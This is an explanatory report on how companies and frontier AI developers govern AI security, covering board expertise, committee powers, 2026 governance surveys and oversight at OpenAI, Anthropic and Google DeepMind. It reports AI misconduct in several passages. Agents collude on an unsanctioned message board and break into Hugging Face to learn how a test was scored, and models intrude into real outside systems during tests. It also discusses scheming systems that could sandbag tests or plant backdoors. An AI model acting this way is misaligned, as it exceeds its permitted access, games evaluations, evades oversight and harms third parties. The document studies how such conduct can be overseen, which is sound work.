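Information about an AI system may also reach directors through very few people. In a survey of 524 senior executives at public companies, 10% attended every board meeting and another 17% attended most (Morrison, 2026, *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness*). Directors had mixed feelings about the depth of the information that management gave them on generative AI, according to PwC's *2024 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2024). Two years later, boards still had a low opinion of the information behind their companies' AI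 strategies (Hodge, 2026, *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*).

The argument for appointing outsiders is that it is easier for them to say no. An employee who blocks a launch has to keep working with the people who wanted it, and may need one of them for a promotion. An outsider with other income has less to lose. But an outside expert who sells testing to the company, or hopes to, also has reasons to be agreeable, so a committee should ask about contracts as well as employment.

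*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) argues that AI is starting to narrow the information gap between directors and executives, because it lets a board analyse and question more. This helps when the facts are in the board papers, but a tool that summarises the papers can't reveal what the project team left out. To find that out, a director needs the logs and somebody who can read them. Directors' own use of AI also needs monitoring. PwC's guidance reports that 40% of directors use AI in their oversight work, and a director who pastes board papers into a private AI account has created shadow AI with some of the company's most confidential documents.

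### A team that investigates and a board that decides

An organisation can also divide the work, so that insiders investigate and outsiders decide. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), published by the research organisation Apollo Research, sets out such a design for frontier developers. It covers internal deployment, the use of a system only inside the company that built it. One of the paper's main concerns is a system that schemes, or covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If staff used such a system to help build its successors, it could plant backdoors in them.

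The design has an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff, and above it an independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They would work together in six steps:

1. The team tests a new system, with help from outside experts, and applies the restrictions that the company's safety policy prescribes for those results.
2. The team reports the results and restrictions to the overseeing board, along with a description of the system's capabilities. The board can ask for more tests.
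3. The board decides whether the company may use the system at all. If so, it writes a policy on who may use it, and for what.
4. The board informs the team, and only then does the team open access.
5. The board shares selected information with the staff who use the system and with government agencies.
6. The team keeps testing and enforcing the limits, and the board checks that people stay within them.

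In step 4, a system stays off until the overseeing board approves it. If the board could only object after launch, the system would keep running during any delay. The board would also have sources of information beyond the team's report. Stix and colleagues suggest dashboards showing who uses the system, logs with automatic lockouts, regular audits of permissions, and channels for staff to report concerns.

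They offer two ways to fill the overseeing board. The company could appoint independent experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Or, once systems become a matter of national security, the members could come from government agencies.

Stix and colleagues present the design as a first prototype, and it has some difficulties. Their list of reviews includes daily checks on usage, which part-time experts could not do without their own staff. The board would also still depend on the team's tests, which could mislead it even if everyone on the team were honest. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming system might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, so they call for tests for scheming before any internal use.

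The power to appoint the board is a bigger problem. The paper draws on the rules for other dangerous products, such as new pesticides, which US manufacturers cannot test without a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency. Manufacturers cannot choose or dismiss the agency's officials, but a company that appoints its own oversight board may also be able to dismiss its members.

Stix and colleagues caution in a footnote that an external board is "not necessarily an infallible solution", because much depends on its final authority and on whether others can overrule or disband it. Their example is OpenAI's earlier board of directors, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but most of the staff threatened to leave and major investors wanted him back. He returned within days, and most of the directors behind the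 dismissal left.

An ordinary deployer doesn't need an external board for an email agent, but it can still separate investigating from deciding. At the boiler company, the testers investigate and should report their results directly to the committee that decides, so that the customer service director can't soften them.

### One expert or general competence?

An expert director can tell when a reassuring answer is wrong. If an executive tells the board that "the agent can only reply to the address on file", most directors will write it down, but an expert will ask what makes that true. Such a question might have prevented the boiler company's incident. *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) reports that nearly half of the directors in a June 2026 survey by the advisory firm BDO thought board members need cybersecurity expertise.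 In the same survey, 80% said their board had a clear framework for overseeing AI adoption and cybersecurity risk, but a board can have a framework and still lack people who can use it well.

If a board relies on one AI expert, the other directors may stop thinking about the subject and defer, leaving no second opinion when the expert is absent, out of date or mistaken. "AI expert" is also a loose description, since someone who has built recommendation systems for ten years may know little about prompt injection. In its guidance, PwC treats a specialist director as one option among several and calls for enough fluency across the board to oversee AI with confidence. Directors can acquire this by using the tools, attending briefings or taking the company's own staff training.

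Fluency of this kind is enough to follow an argument but may not be enough to find its flaws. A board should recruit an expert if it can, and train the other directors well enough to disagree with that person. Otherwise, it should pay for an outside adviser who attends whenever AI security is on the agenda and can speak to the directors without management present.

### Whom will boards recruit?

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) polled about 600 directors of US public companies. When asked to choose up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen, 71% chose AI. When asked to choose up to three AI risks that concerned them most, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, more than chose any other risk.

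But 81% of these directors rated alignment with the board's culture and ways of working "very important" when choosing the next director, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise. Directors could give both criteria the top rating. The expertise category also included sustainability, and directors might have rated expertise in AI or security alone more highly. Even so, the gap of 54 percentage points suggests that boards would favour a candidate who fits in over one who knows more.

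Boards are more likely to recruit a retired chief executive who has learned something about AI, or a former technology executive who already sits on another board, than a security engineer who has spent twenty years finding flaws but has never been a director. Board recruitment in general is moving the same way. The Conference Board's *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) reports that the share of first-time directors is shrinking as companies turn to seasoned executives.

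Boards have a reason to care about fit. A director has only one vote, so an expert whom the others find impossible to work with is likely to be outvoted. The risk is that "fit" comes to mean not asking awkward questions, when asking them is much of a security expert's job.

Some evidence points to change. Among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% a year before. The 39% amounts to about one in five of all directors, since 55% wanted someone replaced. PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) found boards in financial services suddenly looking for AI expertise, and *What Directors Think 2026* reports growing interest in AI specialists. But this demand may not change who sits on boards, as only 36% of the directors who wanted a replacement in 2026 said their boards considered skills gaps in succession planning.

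Most boards will therefore probably learn about AI security from training, advisers and their own executives for some years. That makes the management committee's membership more important, because a security engineer can join it as part of the job, without needing a nominating committee's approval.

### The powers a governing body needs

Even with every seat filled, a committee needs four things to have power: access to staff and records, a budget, the right to stop a deployment, and protection from dismissal for its members. The charter should set these out before the first dispute, while nobody knows whose project the committee will delay.

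Besides receiving reports, members should be able to read the logs, see the raw test results and question engineers without their managers in the room. Stix and colleagues want a written document to specify what their overseeing board can see and request. They also propose an anonymous reporting channel run by an independent third party, so that employees don't have to raise concerns through the people they are worried about.

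The board's budget has to cover testing and outside advice, and it should not come from the department that wants the tool. A sales director who pays for the testers can ask them not to test the attachments. Joseph points out that a governance framework also requires staff, training time and equipment.

The committee's right to stop a deployment has to be technically enforceable. If the department holds the agent's credentials, it can deploy the agent even after the committee refuses. The security team can instead hold the credentials, issue them once the committee has approved the system, and revoke them if the committee changes its mind.

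Protection from dismissal matters most for insiders. If the head of security blocks an executive's project, the executive should not be able to fire, demote or reassign the head of security, or set their bonus. Stix and colleagues would prohibit and penalize retaliation of any kind, and extend the protection to outside evaluators. Outside members can serve fixed terms and be removable only by a vote of the full board of directors.

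No charter can make a committee impossible to overrule, because the board of directors can usually rewrite the charter, and shareholders can replace the board. But a company can make overruling harder to hide. For example, the charter could require the chief executive to give written reasons for overriding a refusal and send them to the audit committee before the system goes live. It could also require the board to wait thirty days and hear the committee's members before abolishing the committee.

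## How many organisations had such a body by 2026, and who was in charge?

By the end of 2026 almost every large company that answered a survey had made someone responsible for AI, at least on paper, but only a minority had a dedicated board committee. None of the main surveys counted governing bodies specifically for AI security. Their questions were about AI risk, AI governance or responsible AI, and mostly about boards of directors, so the figures hardly cover the management committees that approve or refuse individual systems. Most of the surveys also come from firms that sell advice, software or recruitment services in this field, so their questions need close reading.

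### What companies tell their shareholders

Company filings offer the best comparison across years. The accounting firm EY studied those of 80 Fortune 100 companies. Niemann, who leads EY's audit committee forum, reported in October 2025 that about 40% of them (32 companies) disclosed giving at least one board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% (about 9) in 2024. The share that cited AI as part of the board's oversight of risk rose from 16% to 48%. Niemann told Cybersecurity Dive that the choice of committee was "a growing focus".

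Companies usually assign AI oversight to the audit committee. Those that assign it to another committee, such as technology or nominating and governance, tend to describe the work more fully and more often write the duty into the committee's charter. This counts against the audit committee, or at least against how companies have used it, because a duty that isn't in the charter is easy to drop when the accounts fill the meeting. Some of the 32 companies may therefore have a committee that discusses AI but has no written authority to make decisions about it.

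A rise in disclosure can overstate the change in what boards do. A committee may discuss AI for a year or two before the company mentions it in a filing. Niemann's figures on ordinary cybersecurity suggest how large this effect can be. In 2019, 3% of the companies, or two or three of the largest in the country, disclosed that they rehearsed for cyberattacks, and in 2025, 58% did. Very likely, more of them were already rehearsing in 2019 without disclosing it.

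Disclosure can also make a board that does very little look active. Some of the companies that cite AI risk give it its own section in the proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting, while others include it in a list of risks. The share of companies that mention AI when describing directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44%, but most of those that added AI experience to a biography did so for someone already on the board. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics.

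The share of companies that listed AI as a separate risk factor in their annual reports grew at about the same pace, from 14% to 36%. Even so, about 60% of these very large companies disclosed no committee responsible for AI in 2025.

### What security chiefs report

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) gives the results, which were published in October. The AI questions went only to CISOs, and 514 answered: 249 at companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue, 192 at companies with $1 billion to $10 billion, and 73 at larger ones. IANS and Artico first asked these questions in 2026, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

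Among companies with $10 billion or more, 21% (about 15 of 73) had a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI fully in place, compared with 9% of smaller companies (about 40 of 441) and 11% of the whole sample. With only 73 answers from the largest companies, the true share among them could be anywhere from about 12% to 30%, even if they were a random sample.

Between 43% and 48% of companies, depending on size, had no plans for such a committee. The rest of those without one, about a third of the largest companies and a little under half of the others, had presumably started to set one up, planned to, or had a CISO who didn't know. If most of those plans go ahead, the share of companies with a committee could rise quickly in 2027.

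CISOs are reliable sources on who does the security work, but less reliable on how a board divides its own work among committees. Few CISOs sit on the board, and one who presents to the audit committee twice a year may not know what the nominating committee has taken on.

### Which executive is accountable?

IANS and Artico also asked which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance. The table shows the shares for the CISO and the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's information technology.

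| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO is accountable | CIO is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI was the most common answer, at 22% (16 of 73 companies). The CIO was at 18% (13 companies), so the difference could easily be chance. The decline in the CISO's share is much clearer. A plausible explanation is that small companies have few executives to choose from and give responsibility for AI to the one already concerned with risk, while large companies can create a new post.

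Companies usually appoint a chief AI officer to get more AI into use, which makes it harder for that person to refuse a deployment on security grounds. A CIO has a milder version of the same problem. Either can still be accountable for AI governance if a committee with other members decides on risky proposals.

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. Hinton takes this to mean that nobody holds the job, which will be right at some companies, but a CISO would give the same answer if five executives shared the responsibility through a committee. Such a committee can work well if it has the power to decide, unless each member assumes that another is dealing with the problem.

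Companies have been quicker to appoint people than to form committees. Among companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% had a head of AI security, 18% as a dedicated role and 47% combined with another leadership job. Among those below $1 billion, 44% had one, but only 6% as a dedicated role. Nick Kakolowski, research director at IANS, told Hinton that respondents mentioned this new role more often than any other.

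At the largest companies, a head of AI security is about three times as common as a board committee on responsible AI. This is understandable, since an executive can create a post in a week, while a board committee needs directors, a charter and scheduled meetings. But a head of AI security, like a CISO, will often lack authority over other departments. The CISO is accountable for AI governance at only 7% of these companies, so at most of them one executive runs the security work and another makes the final decisions.

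### IBM's survey of Europe and the Gulf

IBM commissioned the largest of the surveys. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 senior executives between 14 and 24 September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% of the organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, including the 26% (about 840) that had a dedicated AI board committee.

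The 98% figure is not very informative, because a board is responsible for every serious risk to its company whether or not anyone has written that down, and an executive who answered "no" would be admitting to neglect. The 26% figure is more informative because a dedicated body either exists or doesn't. The other 72% presumably leave AI to the full board, to one director or to a committee that also has other work.

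Responsibility for AI agents was much less clear in IBM's survey. Asked who had assigned responsibility when an agent causes harm, only 17% of respondents chose the most common answer, the CIO or chief technology officer. A company can therefore be sure that its board oversees AI risk and still not know who is responsible when an agent leaks customer records.

In the same survey, 80% said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, warns against reading this as the share of businesses that suffered a data breach. IBM's definition also covers failures of agents and wrong decisions by AI, and an incident that went no higher than the CIO would count as having reached the top executives. A high figure might even be a good sign, because fewer incidents would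 reach senior leaders at a company with poor reporting.

Of the organisations that had such an incident, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework afterwards, which is 32% of the whole sample. Nordqvist points out that the others may have responded in different ways, such as with training or software changes. The boiler company, for example, responded to the forged emails by changing where it enforced a rule but kept its policy the same, so IBM would not have counted it among the 40%.

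Only 37% of the organisations had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost, although 98% had assigned the risk to the board. While 54% acknowledged gaps or limitations in their governance of vendors' and partners' AI systems, 21% monitored such risks continuously and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

### Why 98%, 40%, 26% and 9% can all be true

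| Source | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf, September 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI risk at board level | 98% |
| Niemann | Filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies, 2025 | Disclosure that at least one board committee, old or new, oversees AI | 40% (11% in 2024) |
| IBM | The same 3,221 executives | A board committee dedicated to AI | 26% |
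| Hinton | 73 CISOs at companies with $10 billion or more in revenue, 2026 | A board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, fully in place | 21% |
| Hinton | 441 CISOs at smaller companies, 2026 | The same | 9% |

If the boiler company were in all of these samples, it would probably count towards the 98%, because its board gets reports on AI incidents. It would count towards the 40% only if its audit committee's list of subjects included AI and the company said so in a public filing. It would count towards neither the 26% nor the 9%, because it has no board committee devoted to AI. Yet its management committee refused the first version of the email agent and restricted the second, and these percentages don't measure whether the companies that do count have done as much.

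Conversely, a bank whose board has a responsible AI committee would count towards every figure in the table that covers its size and country, even if the committee discussed only the fairness of lending models and never security.

Part of the difference also comes from the samples. Fortune 100 companies have more directors and lawyers, and face more questions from investors, than a company with $800 million in revenue, and IBM surveyed no organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees. The gap between IBM's 26% and the 21% at the largest companies in Hinton's article is small enough to be due to chance or to the stricter wording "fully implemented". These figures cover very few small firms or public agencies.

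The clearest evidence of an upward trend is the rise from 11% to 40% in the filings. Even if half of that increase came only from better disclosure, the share would have more than doubled in a year. Most of the growth seems to have come from boards adding AI to the work of an existing committee, usually audit. Committees devoted to AI were still uncommon in 2026, and the share of companies with a committee that has a written remit for AI security is unknown.

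### Policies and daily practice

Written AI policies are much more common than the means to enforce them. In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with autonomous AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Of the 91% whose companies were testing or using agents, about half had not updated their governance to deal with them.

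Some companies also bypassed their own governance processes to deploy AI faster. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of EY's respondents knew of a case at their organisation. One case was enough for a "yes", so the figure doesn't measure the share of deployments that escaped review. Still, these bypasses make the existence of a committee, which the other surveys count, weak evidence that risky systems go through it.

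In an earlier EY poll, 500 leaders of large US technology companies estimated that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight (*autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind*, 2026). This can only be a rough guess, because executives could act on the unapproved projects if they knew exactly which ones they were. In the same poll, 85% prioritised speed to market over exhaustive vetting.

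A separate IANS and Artico survey of 113 CISOs covered several duties of a governing body. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 66% of organisations had a stand-alone AI policy and 60% kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audited or recertified their inventory. About 71% had never run adversarial tests on their AI systems, and 37% said such testing wasn't currently a priority. Jeff Brown, who teaches for IANS, calls the lack of a defined risk appetite the most common governance gap.

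Brown's remark casts doubt on one of IBM's more reassuring results. When companies wanted to deploy AI before their governance was ready, 56% went ahead "within agreed risk limits" and 33% waited. But if a company hasn't defined its risk appetite, it has few agreed limits to stay within.

The gap between authority and control is widest for AI agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports the results, published in December, of an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. In 41% of organisations, agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. This is a demanding standard, since an organisation with excellent controls on only a third of its agents would not meet it. Still, most of the organisations that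 had given agents this much authority must have fallen short of it.

In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of the 950 senior business leaders surveyed lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. PwC found that boards were still developing the skills, information and practices they need to oversee AI.

### Did any of these bodies ever refuse anything?

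None of these surveys reports how many proposals a committee received, how many it refused, and whether the refused systems stayed out of use. Without this information, readers cannot tell a working committee from one that approves every proposal.

EY's September survey gives the best sign in any of the surveys that scrutiny has effects. According to Neely, 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. But a changed decision may be a refusal, a new condition or a two-week delay, and companies that hold formal reviews are probably more careful than the rest. EY also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells assurance.

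There is better evidence that governance delays AI projects than that it blocks them. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. The figure does not show how carefully committees reviewed projects, because a committee can take weeks to approve a project without examining it.

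A count of refusals would also need careful interpretation. A committee that refused nothing all year may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or departments may have learned what it won't accept and stopped proposing it. The conditions a committee attaches to its approvals matter as much as its refusals, as they did at the boiler company. Neely suggests that executives ask when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision at their company. Given a bypass rate of 47%, they should also ask whether the department followed the reviewers' decision.

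## Who oversees security at the companies that build the models, and did it hold in 2026?

One committee is known to have delayed AI models. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, Kolter told the court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

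Even so, this is better evidence of a working committee than anything in the surveys of ordinary companies. But frontier developers have a problem that most deployers don't, because a new model can do damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, when the committee had no release to delay.

### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, with Altman among its first members. The committee reviewed the company's safeguards for 90 days, and that September the board made it an independent oversight committee without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Kolter as chair and three other members: the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Executives brief the committee on safety tests before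 major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025).

The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. The committee now belongs to the foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. The company's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security",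 so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. However, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the restructuring. If the whole foundation board voted on a disputed launch, most of the voters would be directors of the company that wanted to launch.

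Anthropic has no board committee of this kind, but it does have the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, and choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

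Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches safeguards to a model's capabilities. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two sent their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead. The policy did not require either body to approve the release. Trustees who objected could replace directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that would take much longer than a launch. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

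Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, relies on internal councils. Its website describes a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning future systems that match people at most mental work. In February 2025 the company's safety framework named both councils as examples of bodies that would approve its response to a dangerous capability. Stelling and colleagues assessed a later version of the framework and found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

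| Company | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's leaders, or the Safety and Security Committee against their wishes | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive. The foundation's board decides who sits on the committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board could intervene by instructing or replacing the chief executive | The board can dismiss the chief executive. The trust can replace the directors it elects |
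| Google DeepMind | Executives, after review by internal councils. The framework does not name the person who decides | Google's management, and ultimately Alphabet's board |

Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI has given a group outside management explicit power to halt a particular release. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company than most of OpenAI's foundation directors, but they have only indirect power over a single model. The members of Google DeepMind's councils work for the company whose products they review.

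### What twelve companies put in writing

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would limit catastrophic risks from their models, and twelve did so. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria, using practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power as the ideal. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

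Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best governance commitment of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

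Stelling and colleagues found board-level oversight of risk at only three of the twelve companies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this measure. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the scaling policy and received reports but had no designated committee. A stricter count would exclude Anthropic, leaving two. Naver scored only 10% overall, which shows that a company's framework can provide for strong board oversight while committing it to little else.

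Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body besides its board. Its trust scored 75%, Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance bodies" scored 10%, and most of the rest scored zero. Committees of managers were just as rare. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, scored 90% for one, but the median was zero. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also note that OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, which limits that group's ability to challenge them.

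These scores measure what companies promised, which can differ from what they did. The paper's example is xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the usual document on the model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing the results. A company may also do more than it publishes.

Some of the findings are now out of date. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Its committee now sits on the board of a separate legal entity, so OpenAI arguably has a further oversight body too, though that board has mostly the same members as the company's. Anthropic's score does not reflect version 3 of its policy. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic explained at length why it made the change, which companies that weakened their frameworks have not always done.

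In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the EU. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the 2025 framework. For example, the older document applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely covers models it deploys to others. The test that went wrong in July involved a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI faces legal penalties in California if it breaks the new framework, so it has stronger reasons to keep the narrower set of promises.

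### Ten weeks inside OpenAI

The July break-in began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly, it seemed, to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private material.

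OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem long before the attack. Not For Private Gain put together the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures and other public sources.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start to use the message board. A team notices agents communicating as early as May but does not understand what it means |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
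| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face follows |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The first and last of these dates are ten weeks apart. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were behind it. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests. One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

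OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the company's investigation, but Not For Private Gain found nothing public on whether, during those ten weeks, anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody did, OpenAI needs a rule about which warnings must reach the committee and how fast. If somebody did, the committee either accepted the risk or failed to see it, and a faster warning would not have helped.

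The committee may well not have been told. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The briefings that OpenAI described in 2024 take place before major releases. Engineers typically decide quickly among themselves whether to resume a test after a server crash, and OpenAI's responders had already advised that this one could continue.

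A different committee might not have done better. In the two-tier design that Stix and colleagues proposed for internal use, the overseeing board approves the system after the team has tested it, but here the testing itself caused the harm. Even with an approval step before the test, somebody would have had to ask what the agents could reach if the isolation failed. Someone would also have needed clear authority to stop the test on 27 June, and an instruction to do so when in doubt.

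Several months before the break-in, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let outsiders study the risk from misaligned agents inside frontier developers, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this pilot exercise, for which all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Staff at OpenAI could also stop a system when they recognised the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a day before the Hugging Face disclosure, describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and restored it on a limited basis only after building new tests and monitoring the model's whole course of action, which is close to what should have happened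 in June.

### Intrusions at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate incident.

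Anthropic made this assessment of its own models, while METR investigated OpenAI's case from outside. Internal investigators know the systems and can see everything, but they also have reasons to prefer an explanation that is easy to repair, such as a configuration error. Anthropic criticised its models as well as citing a configuration error, which makes its account more credible.

The public knows even less about the role of Anthropic's trustees than about that of OpenAI's committee. The trust receives reports before a release, and these intrusions happened in tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also got into another company's systems during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported the same of Google's Gemini in September.

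All four developers therefore had the same kind of failure, although their top-level oversight was very different. OpenAI had a committee with an explicit power to halt releases, and Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious of those known by September. This does not show that the committee was useless or that Anthropic's trust was better, because the number and severity of incidents also depend on how many such tests a company ran and how capable its models were. The simplest explanation is that all these bodies focused on releases, while security tests of powerful agents had become dangerous before the release stage.

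### Changes inside OpenAI

OpenAI had started to reorganise its safety staff before the disclosure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to a vice-president of research and safety. The effect of this change depends on what the vice-president does when a safety finding threatens a research deadline. Because one person oversees both areas, such a conflict may never reach the chief executive, let alone the committee.

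A dispute followed over the preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that the work is divided among senior staff. The remaining question is whether anyone combines the separate findings. By OpenAI's account Jain does, in which case the committee would depend heavily on one executive's summary.

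OpenAI also paused some training and testing as its upcoming model Astra approached what it calls a critical capability for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and a plan to update its 2025 framework, which contained no specific safeguards for a model at that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before updating the framework.

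On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives his reasons. He thinks AI may soon do AI research by itself and improve very quickly, and that today's training can teach agents to pursue reward in ways that undermine human control. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

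Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. His appointment gave the committee a technical expert who had publicly called the company's course unsafe, which is unusual on any board. The agreement with California also legally required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The company would have had to appoint someone by late October even without the break-in, though not necessarily a critic.

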